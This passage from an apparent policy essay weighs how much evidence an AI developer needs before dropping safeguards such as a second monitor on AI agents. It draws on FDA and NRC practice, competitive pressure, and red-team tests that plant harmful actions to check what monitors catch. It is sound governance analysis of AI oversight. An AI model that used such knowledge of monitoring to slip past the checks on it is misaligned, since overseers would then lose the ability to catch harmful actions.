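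The strict standard should apply only to the few changes that could do great harm, and an outsider should check how the company classifies the rest. Suppose the company labels 100 changes a year as minor, but five of them are major. An outsider who examined 20 at random would have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. That is probably enough to make staff label changes carefully, provided wrong labels have consequences.

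### Can there be evidence about a danger that hasn't appeared yet?

Nobody has data on harm from a model that doesn't exist yet. This is a good reason to require less evidence for adding a safeguard, since waiting for proof of danger could mean waiting until a disaster happens. It is a weaker reason to require less evidence for loosening a safeguard, because the developer can keep the safeguard in place until it has the evidence.

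But a company that adopted safeguards easily and could rarely remove them would accumulate useless ones. To avoid this, it could borrow from the FDA's plans and state, when it adopts a safeguard, what test results would justify dropping it. Small trials could supply some of the evidence. For example, the company might turn off the second monitor for a few agents that have no access to the internet or to important systems, and compare what the first monitor catches with what human reviewers find.

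New types of nuclear reactor have a similar problem, because they lack the operating history of older designs. The NRC's 2026 proposal would let owners of these reactors update their methods of analysis as data came in, under a process the agency had approved. The NRC's advisory committee doubts that this will be easy, because checking a method also takes data. An AI developer should expect the same difficulty with a new kind of safeguard, and allow time for it.

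### Rivals will not wait

A developer that spends weeks gathering evidence may lose customers to one that doesn't. Plant owners face less of this risk, because every American plant has the same regulator and an owner can't easily take another's customers by skipping an evaluation.

A rival's conduct can affect how much evidence is reasonable. If a rival has already released the same dangerous capability without protection, dropping a safeguard against it may add less harm. Suppose this reduces the possible harm from 99 times the benefit to nine times. The required confidence that the change is safe then falls from 99% to 90%. Directors who start out 70% confident would need evidence that is about four times as likely if the change is safe as if it is unsafe, instead of 42 times. The company would still have to meet conditions like those in OpenAI's clause on rivals.

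This argument doesn't apply when a competitor is merely faster. A competitor's early launch makes waiting more expensive, but it has no bearing on whether one monitor is enough. If directors decide to drop the second monitor anyway, they should record that they are accepting a greater risk for commercial reasons, and not describe the change as safe.

The wait may also be shorter than the objection implies. Planting 40 harmful actions might take a few days and an outside attack a couple of weeks, and both could begin before the product was ready. OpenAI's second pause in 2026 lasted 11 days, so a leading developer can evidently accept a delay of about that length. A delay of several months would be much harder to accept without a law that held every developer to the same standard.
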